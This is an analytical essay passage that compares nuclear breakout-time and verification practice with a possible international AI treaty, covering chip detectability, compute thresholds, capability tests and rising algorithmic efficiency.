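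Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* examines whether inspectors could catch violations of rules on training AI with very large numbers of specialised chips, enforced through mechanisms built into the chips. He calls a difficulty manageable if a nuclear inspection system that faced one at least as great was adopted and succeeded. By that standard, he thinks states could manage the secrecy, cost and legal obstacles if they prepared. They would need ways to check hardware without exposing what it was computing, and a limited inspection system set up early and expanded later.

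The nuclear record gives this some support. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest system of each type, but weaker predecessors repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear plants. Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection, and governments strengthened the system afterwards. Baker's argument concerns how quickly others would detect a violation. Even if he is right, negotiators would still need a separate estimate of the breakout time, which is how quickly the violator would finish.

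### What inspectors could detect

Baker finds no obvious AI equivalent of the stray uranium particles that inspectors can sometimes collect at a distance from the centrifuges. Sastry and colleagues note that chips are also harder to detect at ports and borders because they aren't radioactive.

A data centre of the size used for the largest training runs is probably harder to hide than a centrifuge plant, which might need no more room than a tennis court. Sastry and colleagues describe a supercomputer with 20,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's standard AI chip of the time. It draws over 25 megawatts before cooling (10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips), and the buildings that house such machines can cover several football fields. Sastry and colleagues also cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an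 NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of Amazon's 960-megawatt campus at a nuclear power station, where outsiders could monitor both the reactor and the data centre.

This advantage shrinks if a violator can divide the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. At the same rate of consumption, each site would need about 6.4 megawatts, a much less conspicuous load. Sastry and colleagues add that a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, though at considerable extra cost.

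The detectability of nuclear programs is not fixed either. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) discussed a commercial plan to enrich uranium with lasers, which GE Hitachi promoted as needing less space and energy than centrifuges. A secret plant with those advantages might also be harder to find.

Inspectors could find a data centre without learning what its computers are doing. They can measure how far the operator of an enrichment plant has enriched the gas, but at a data centre, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), they would find no physical trace that separates permitted from forbidden computation. They would have to rely on records. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, suggests that an agreement could require data centres to produce logs or use chips that confirm cryptographically how their owners have used them.

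A detailed log of a training run might reveal how a company builds its best models, whereas a uranium sample shows the enrichment level but reveals little about the centrifuge's design. Daley expects each improvement in monitoring to expose more of what the other side wants to keep secret. The same conflict between monitoring and secrecy limited the nuclear test ban. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, partly because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. An AI agreement might similarly exclude sites that its parties refuse to open to inspection, and a breakout estimate would then have to assume that a violator could use them.

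### Machines that leave no stockpile

Chips that spend a year answering customers' questions leave behind nothing comparable to the enriched uranium a centrifuge plant would produce in that time. Their owner cannot save unused computing power for later, so a law-abiding data centre does not move closer to a forbidden training run simply by operating.

Chips are more reassuring than centrifuges in this respect. Iran's breakout time fell after 2019 largely because its centrifuges kept adding to its stock of enriched uranium and enriching it further. A data centre's breakout time would be the same after five years of ordinary service as on the first day, provided the model, the task and the number of chips did not change.

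Negotiators have no stockpile of computing to remove, and the holder of a trained model can copy it, so chips are the main physical quantity left to bargain over.

Chips also remain useful after a violation. A second bomb requires as much enriched uranium as the first, but a developer who has trained a dangerous model can run it on the same chips and use it more widely without training it again. Crisis Group's objection that one bomb's worth of uranium makes a poor deterrent has no close counterpart in AI, because a single successful training run could be enough.

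### Who makes the machines

Chip production is much more concentrated than the nuclear supply chain. Sastry and colleagues report that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules among its member countries. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors used in data centres.

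The controlled chips are also a small part of the chip trade. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of the same research, puts high-end AI chips at under 1% of advanced chips made in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Inspectors could track them without tracking the chips in every phone and car.

Kahn and Horowitz object that the concentration is temporary, and that Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up. Sastry and colleagues partly agree, noting that American export controls encourage others to build a supply chain without American parts. But the comparison with uranium is less one-sided than Kahn and Horowitz suggest. They contrast chips with raw materials that are finite and geographically concentrated, while Baker regards uranium sources and processing equipment as relatively decentralised. Weapons-grade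 uranium is scarce mainly because enrichment is difficult. Chips are scarce because they are difficult to manufacture, and that process is probably harder to reproduce than enrichment. Iran could build centrifuges in its own workshops, but few countries could make their own advanced AI chips.

The concentration of chip production makes the number of machines in a breakout estimate less uncertain, because a violator without its own chip industry would have to finish with the chips it already had and any it could smuggle. The estimate would be less secure for China, which is building such an industry, and concentration does nothing about chips that have already left the factory.

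### When the permitted stock is breakout capacity

The hardest difference to deal with is that an agreement would permit the same chips a violator would use. Switching a cluster from running a chatbot to training a new model takes only different software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty (2025), identifies two ways to handle this in its notes: make sure nobody has the hardware, or verify that its owners do not use it for dangerous training.

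The size of the problem depends on how much computing goes to serving customers. Sastry and colleagues cite older estimates of the share used for inference, which means running finished models. Google put it at 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning, and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90% of its workload. If a company used 90% of its chips for customers and 10% for permitted training, a forbidden run that would take twenty months on the training chips would take two months on all the chips. An inspector who counted only the training chips would overstate the breakout time tenfold.

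That example assumes that every chip is suitable. Large training runs need fast connections between chips, and some of the chips serving customers may be too scattered or poorly linked. An accurate estimate would require judging which chips are suitable. The draft treaty would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Those chips would resemble the centrifuges Iran kept in storage, though restarting a data centre would probably take less time than rebuilding cascades.

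Dual use alone does not distinguish AI chips from uranium enrichment, because civilian enrichment plants also provide breakout capacity. Iran described its enrichment as peaceful, yet by May 2025 its plants could do enough enrichment work in a year to make nearly nine bombs' worth of material from natural uranium.

Uranium and AI chips differ in how much civilian activity a state must give up to lengthen its breakout time. A country can run nuclear power stations without centrifuges by buying its fuel abroad. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States pursues such arrangements with nearly 50 countries. Smaller countries could make a similar bargain over AI by renting computing power from foreign data centres. This would not help with the United States and China, which own most of the chips and would be the most important parties to a pause. Halving their stocks would roughly double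 the time needed for a given training run, but it would also halve the computing power available for lawful services. Any breakout time gained this way would therefore have a commercial cost, which the JCPOA's negotiators largely avoided.

Klyman and Piliero attribute the nuclear advantage to "hard lines" between peaceful and military use, saying that enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium have no peaceful purpose. This overstates the case, since France reprocesses spent fuel to make new fuel for its reactors. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues more generally that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay. States settled these disputes through political, legal and technical negotiation, and adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always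 the most reliable. The JCPOA's 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment was a bargain of this kind.

Röhrlich's reply shows that AI's lack of a natural boundary is no reason not to set one. Negotiators could cap the size of training runs, for example, as they capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%. But an inspector can check enrichment by testing a sample of gas, while checking the size of a training run depends on trustworthy records kept by the chips or their owners.

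Engineers might be able to build a physical boundary into the hardware. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists the option of limiting the connections between chips, which could leave them able to serve customers but poor at large training runs. A violator would then have to remove or work around the restriction, and the time this took would count towards the breakout time. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports that hardware controls are possible in principle but may take several years to develop and deploy. Until then, anyone making a cautious estimate has to assume that every suitable chip in ordinary service is available for a violation.

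## Capability tests: why AI has no significant quantity

An AI breakout estimate requires both a count of the violator's chips and the amount of computing the violator needs to produce a dangerous model. Nobody can calculate the second without first deciding what counts as dangerous. The candidates to replace the nuclear endpoint of 25 kg are a limit on the computing used in training, a result on a test of dangerous abilities, and a broad milestone such as AI that can do AI research by itself.

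### Limits on training compute

A compute threshold is the closest equivalent to a quantity of uranium, and a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before training begins. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra legal duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can contest this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes such thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk, and a filter can be useful even if it catches many harmless models.

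MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Inspectors would have to approve runs above 10^22. The paper says it would be preferable to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. It also admits that nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, so it sets a low limit, slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model at the time.

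Other proposals set the limit much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements. Four of them specify a limit above which they would ban training, and these limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. By comparison, the plausible amounts of uranium needed for a first bomb differed by a factor of less than four.

The table shows how a breakout estimate varies across this range, assuming a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed.

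| Size of training run | Who uses this figure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft | 1.5 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | one other proposal; the EU's presumption | 15 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | none of the four proposals | 4.8 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | two proposals | 4 years |

Training compute is also an unreliable guide to danger. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, and none of them caused a catastrophe. A compute limit can miss dangerous models, because developers can give a small model much of a large one's ability with far less computing by training it on the large model's outputs, a method known as distillation. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP, would close this gap by counting the training of both models and any later fine-tuning. Experts disagree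 about whether to count any computing used after the initial training. The computing needed for a given ability also falls over time, as the next section describes.

Better inspections would not solve this problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors could prove a developer had stayed below a given number of operations, someone would still have to show that the rule addressed the danger.

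### Tests of dangerous abilities

A test of what a model can do should be a better guide to danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its test results in documents called system cards and judges each major model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets the second, CB-2, if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

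In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" in its September *System Card* (2026), and placed Mythos 5.2 below the CB-2 threshold in November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

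Judgements like these depend on how the company words the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 once referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic changed this to replacing world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. The company regards the change as a clarification, but two inspectors, one using each wording, could reach opposite verdicts on a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could help capable groups without replacing their experts. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updates to the thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research.

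Another approach is to measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

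Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This doesn't rule out that the models helped, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and more than double the chance of success.

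Written tests would have produced more alarming results than the trial, because leading models already outscored experts on questions about laboratory methods. But both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System card* that it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help with biological weapons. The two findings are compatible because Hong and colleagues looked for a measurable effect, while Anthropic asked whether it could exclude one. The IAEA also defines a significant quantity by what it cannot exclude, so Anthropic's rule is arguably closer to the nuclear precedent. But an agreement using that rule would have set its endpoint at or below the level of a commercial model in 2025, while one requiring a proven effect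 would have set it higher.

### Broad milestones

Some agreements aim to prevent a much larger change, such as superintelligence. MIRI's draft defines this as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. This definition describes the danger directly, but no inspector could safely test for it, and a definite positive result would come too late. The draft therefore also bans activities that lead towards superintelligence, and it would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build one.

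Automated AI research is an earlier milestone that is important for breakout time because it could speed up the violator's remaining work. In July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for this ability. The model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and had not dramatically accelerated their work. In September Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1, based on the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, internal measures of research speed and outside testing.

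This evidence can support a judgement about a finished model, but it can't supply the number a breakout calculation needs. Nobody can say how many more FLOP a developer would need to get from Mythos 5.1 to a model that replaces its researchers. Companies may also hand over research one task at a time, so even people inside a laboratory might disagree about when AI had taken over the research.

### Ability rises by degrees and unevenly

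In AI Frontiers, Kahn and Horowitz argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI grows with its performance. They allow that superintelligence could be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting advantage. Below that level, any threshold will separate models with nearly the same abilities.

Scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, show how quickly models can go from far below a threshold to far above it. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the best model had scored 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems kept private for testing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 19%, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test.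 Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems then in use, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the group corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven in June. Faulty problems may have caused some early failures, but flaws in 19 problems cannot account for a rise from 6% to nearly 98%.

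Suppose an agreement had set its threshold at a score of 50%. In July 2025 the best model would have seemed far from reaching it, and fourteen months later the best model would have been well past it. Moving from 49% to 51% would not have marked any particular change in what a model could do in the world.

The same model can also score poorly on a related test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. Models also have different strengths. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra at 170 on its index of mathematical ability and 164 on its index for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A single threshold for general ability would hide such differences, while separate thresholds for biology, hacking and AI research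 would give an agreement several endpoints and several breakout times.

### Test scores can be too low or too high

Unlike uranium's enrichment level, a model's score on a capability test depends on how the tester uses the model, so most tests give only a minimum for what a determined user could achieve.

Repeated attempts alone can raise a model's score. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the Tier 4 problems in one run and 17% over two, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four on a test of reconstructing how software works without seeing its source code.

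The software around a model can matter more. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard interface and 99.9% with a different set-up. When Epoch AI compared models on the easier tiers of FrontierMath in October 2025, the only system with web search solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. Further training can also add capability, so MIRI's draft has a separate limit for models that already exist.

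Something similar may have happened in the biology trial. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and two-fifths of those with access to it never uploaded an image to the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because better tools and more practised users could get more from the same models.

A score can also be too high. OpenAI worried that its models might have seen old software flaws during training, so it built a new hacking test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39% on the new one, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may have been harder, so the drop does not show how much of the original score came from memory. Some tests stop being informative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had reached the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation,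 but called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.

Scores that are too low are a greater worry for a breakout estimate than scores that are too high. A violator could spend months improving the tools and instructions around a permitted model, without the large training run inspectors would be looking for. An estimate made by dividing FLOP by chip speed would leave out this route to the dangerous ability.

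### The danger level moves

The level at which AI becomes dangerous depends directly on the defences it would have to overcome. Better air defences, by contrast, might reduce the harm a nuclear attacker could do, but they do not change the 25 kg of uranium a bomb needs.

This is clearest in computer security, where the skill that lets a model break into software also lets it find flaws for others to repair. During OpenAI's tests, Astra discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the software's maintainers. Anthropic sells a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to search companies' code for weaknesses and suggest fixes. If defenders made enough repairs, a model that could cause great damage this year might cause much less next year.

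Using AI to secure important systems would raise the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous, but only after a delay. The MIRI agreement anticipates a period in which AI can attack these systems before defenders have used it to secure them. It also says that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker.

The danger level can fall as well. Many of the novices in the biology trial struggled with practical skills, and Hong and colleagues note that their results do not cover AI combined with automated laboratory equipment. If such equipment became common, the same model might be enough to help a novice succeed. An agreement's threshold would then be too high, even though no developer had trained a new model.

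### Crossing a threshold without knowing

Nobody produces a bomb's worth of 90% enriched uranium by accident. Operators have to configure centrifuge cascades and keep them running, and they can measure the enrichment level as they go. AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, and the tests may miss some capabilities. A developer could therefore cross a capability threshold while trying to obey an agreement.

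A compute limit avoids much of this problem. A training run of 10^22 FLOP would take 16 H100 chips about a week, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to exceed a limit set at that level by mistake. But a developer could stay under a compute limit and still end up with a model more capable than anyone expected.

Arms control has little experience with capability tests. MIRI's draft agreement cites the treaty protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. That wording makes purpose part of the offence, so similar wording for AI would not cover someone who made a superintelligence unintentionally. The draft would therefore let inspectors examine a model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

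Accidental crossing also disrupts the comparison between breakout time and response time. Nuclear breakout time starts when a state decides to break the rules, and inspectors look for signs of that decision. With AI there may be no decision to detect. If a permitted run produces a dangerous model, the breakout time has already passed before anyone, including the developer, knows there is anything to respond to.

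### How low a conventional line would have to be

Negotiators could still resolve all these difficulties by agreeing on a threshold, as they did for uranium, if they set it low enough to be safe. MIRI's drafters note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They also allow for mistakes by having a technical body test new models and, in an emergency, change the limits for up to thirty days without the governing council's approval.

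A conventional line works well for defining a violation. The nuclear system used two conventional lines for different purposes. The 3.67% enrichment cap defined a violation, while the 25 kg significant quantity marked the end of the breakout calculation. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP resembles the 3.67% cap because its drafters chose it expecting models below it to be safe. A violator who went slightly over it would probably still have a harmless model. To calculate how long they had to respond, the other parties would need to know how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

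Any figure between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP has some support among the proposals. If negotiators wanted a breakout time of one year, the number of H100 chips a party could safely keep would vary by the same factor of 1,000, again assuming the chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

| Run that produces a dangerous model | Chips that would take one year |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 |
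| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 |

The cautious choice, the top row, might be acceptable for small groups of chips outside inspected sites. MIRI's draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach even 10^24 FLOP. No such group could carry out a dangerous run quickly under any of the four assumptions, so the uncertainty matters little for groups this small.

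Limiting a whole country to 80 chips would rule out large data centres and end most of its AI industry. Governments would have to accept that loss without knowing whether the true figure was 80 or 80,000. The uncertainty about uranium was much easier to allow for. If a bomb needed 7 kg rather than the official 25 kg, keeping the same breakout time would have meant cutting Iran's centrifuges by a little under three-quarters.

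For some dangers, even the lowest capability threshold would come too late. If an agreement used Anthropic's CB-1 threshold as its endpoint, the breakout time would be zero, because Mythos 5.1 has already crossed it. When estimates of Iran's breakout time became too short, analysts could switch from the time needed for one bomb to the time needed for five, but AI capability has no unit that would allow the same change.

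## Measurements of AI progress: why the rate does not hold still

A centrifuge does the same amount of separative work each year regardless of how much enriched uranium is already stockpiled. Using enriched uranium as feed reduces the work remaining, but analysts can calculate that reduction in advance from the enrichment level.

AI development has no equivalent constant. Suppose negotiators agreed on a dangerous capability and somehow learned how many FLOP it would take to produce today. A year later the number would be lower because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less compute. A developer's existing models may also help its staff find those improvements sooner. Both effects shorten a breakout, but published measurements of how much vary widely.

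### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of compute yields. It rises when developers improve a model's design, training procedure or data. Analysts often use a measure called effective compute, which is the FLOP used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If efficiency has tripled since then, a training run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26 effective FLOP.

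*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early estimate that several later analyses relied on. It found that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose nearly threefold a year. With updated data, the 95% interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5 to 64 times.

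Most newer estimates of how fast training efficiency improves are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a 6-, 10- or 20-fold gain per year, depending on the method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* weights some capability levels more than others to reach its headline figure; the median across levels is 16-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measures the cost of running models. The price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

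Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, surveyed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from February 2026. His best guess was that efficiency grows by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor lies between 2 and 50. The range is wide mainly because developers often keep their training compute secret, which leaves few models to compare. An estimate based on a single pair of models can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would grow by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

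Many of these estimates track how little compute later developers needed to match a capability that someone else had already reached. Those developers could sometimes distill a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. During a pause, a violator trying to build the first model above the permitted level would have no stronger model to learn from. The high catch-up rates therefore apply better to a violator trying to reproduce a dangerous model that already exists.

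### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the gains by training small models. They started with a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and removed improvements one at a time to see how much more compute the older version needed. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, an earlier design, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9. Ho and colleagues had estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

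Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they varied the size of the training runs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. They extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. They estimated that, at that size, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers had multiplied efficiency by 352, a better balance between model size and training data by another 3.7, and everything else they counted by only 2.6. Together these multiplied efficiency by about 3,360, or 2.1 per year. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only 20 times.

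Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how analysts could mistake the effects of scale for a steady flow of new inventions. They compare each year's models with an old design, and the Transformer's lead over that design widens as training runs grow. Much of the measured progress therefore comes from using one invention at larger scale. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of growing Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with a standard Transformer.

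If future improvements also depend on scale, they will help a small covert project less than a large laboratory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two simple formulas, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 10, in arbitrary units, so that C is 100 under either formula. If researchers raise A to 20 while T stays at 10, the first formula gives 200, but the second still gives 100. If the second formula held, a violator would gain nothing from better algorithms until it acquired more compute. The second formula is deliberately extreme, and the truth probably lies between the two.

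Such a project would still benefit from past discoveries. At 40% of its rated speed, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, close to the 2023 scale in Gundlach and colleagues' projection. A project with even a handful of hidden chips could therefore get most of the Transformer's advantage. But it might not benefit from future discoveries that help only in much larger runs.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. Epoch AI's article notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the projection to 2023 spans a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues also left out training that teaches models to reason before answering, which another estimate equates to about a tenfold increase in initial training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large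 runs because they expected to have more compute each year. A violator with a fixed supply of compute would have reason to look for different methods.

Better data may also help a small project, and a covert one could download the public datasets that Patel and Han (2026) tested in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models of up to 10^19 FLOP using these datasets and public model designs, all from 2019 to 2025. Newer data multiplied efficiency by 12, while newer designs multiplied it by 3.7. The best combination improved by 1.57 times a year, about half the rate Ho and colleagues found, as one would expect if many gains appear only at larger scales. But Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter more for small models than for large ones, because small models have less room for poor material.

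### What a changing rate does to a breakout estimate

Suppose a violator has chips with the same total computing power as 100,000 H100s and runs them at 40% of their rated speed. They perform about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If efficiency stays fixed, the violator reaches an illustrative endpoint of 10^27 FLOP in 0.8 years, 10^28 in 8 years and 10^29 in 80.

If efficiency grows by a factor r each year, each month's work counts for more than the last. After t years the violator has accumulated this much effective compute, measured at the efficiency of the starting date:

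effective compute = 1.25 × 10^27 × (r^t − 1) / ln r

Setting this equal to the endpoint and solving for t gives the breakout times in the table. The rate of 10 is Ho's 2026 best guess, and 2 and 50 are the lower and upper ends of that estimate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 years | 8 years | 80 years |
| 2× | 0.6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
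| 3× | 0.6 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 10× | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 50× | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

An analyst who ignored a yearly tripling in efficiency would overstate the longest breakout time by a factor of about 20. The error hardly matters for the shortest one, because the violator finishes before efficiency has improved much. Ignoring the tripling therefore matters most for the long estimates that would make an agreement look safe.

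A threefold error in the uranium quantity has a much simpler effect. If a bomb needed only a third of a significant quantity, the JCPOA's 5,060 centrifuges would take 4.2 months to enrich enough uranium instead of 12.7, and if it needed three times as much, they would take 38 months. The estimate would still be off by the same factor next year. If a bomb needs only a third as much uranium, negotiators can correct for the error by allowing a third as many centrifuges.

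Cutting the number of machines delays an AI violator less than the nuclear calculation implies. If efficiency stayed fixed, halving the violator's chips to 50,000 would add eight years to the 10^28 estimate. If efficiency tripled every year, the same cut would add only about seven months, because better methods would soon make up for the missing hardware.

The estimate would also go out of date even if everyone obeyed the agreement. If efficiency tripled every year, the breakout time for 10^28 FLOP would fall from 2.1 years at signing to 1.2 after one year and 0.6 after two, with no change in the number of chips. Keeping the breakout time constant would require either regular cuts in hardware or restrictions on the research that improves efficiency.

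The formula favours the violator by assuming that a training run can use every improvement as soon as someone finds it. In practice, developers have to fix many choices before they start. A violator who had to commit to a method before training could reach 10^28 fastest by waiting about two years and then training for eleven months. That would take 2.9 years instead of 2.1, but inspectors looking for a large training run would see nothing for most of that time.

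### AI that speeds up AI research

The table assumes a constant yearly gain, although AI may be raising it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

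These percentages do not measure how much faster OpenAI improves its models. The speedup depends on how much of a project's time goes to such tasks. If they take up a fifth of the time and agents finish 46% of them instantly, the project becomes about 9% shorter; if they take up all of it, the project becomes 46% shorter. Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, and they leave out the time spent checking results and cleaning up after failures.

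*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, Fortune, 2026) reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and that people still set the research priorities. The agents are also expensive to run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the highest spending at $23,000 a day for one researcher. A covert project would have to run its agents on chips it could otherwise use for training.

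METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the overall rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

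The estimated acceleration depends on the data and method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The scores also come from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller for messier work.

If a violator's own models doubled the speed of research, and this turned a yearly tripling of efficiency into a ninefold gain, the breakout time would fall from 2.1 years to 1.3 for 10^28 FLOP and from 4.1 years to 2.4 for 10^29. This conversion is only illustrative, because METR measured progress in capability from all sources, including additional compute.

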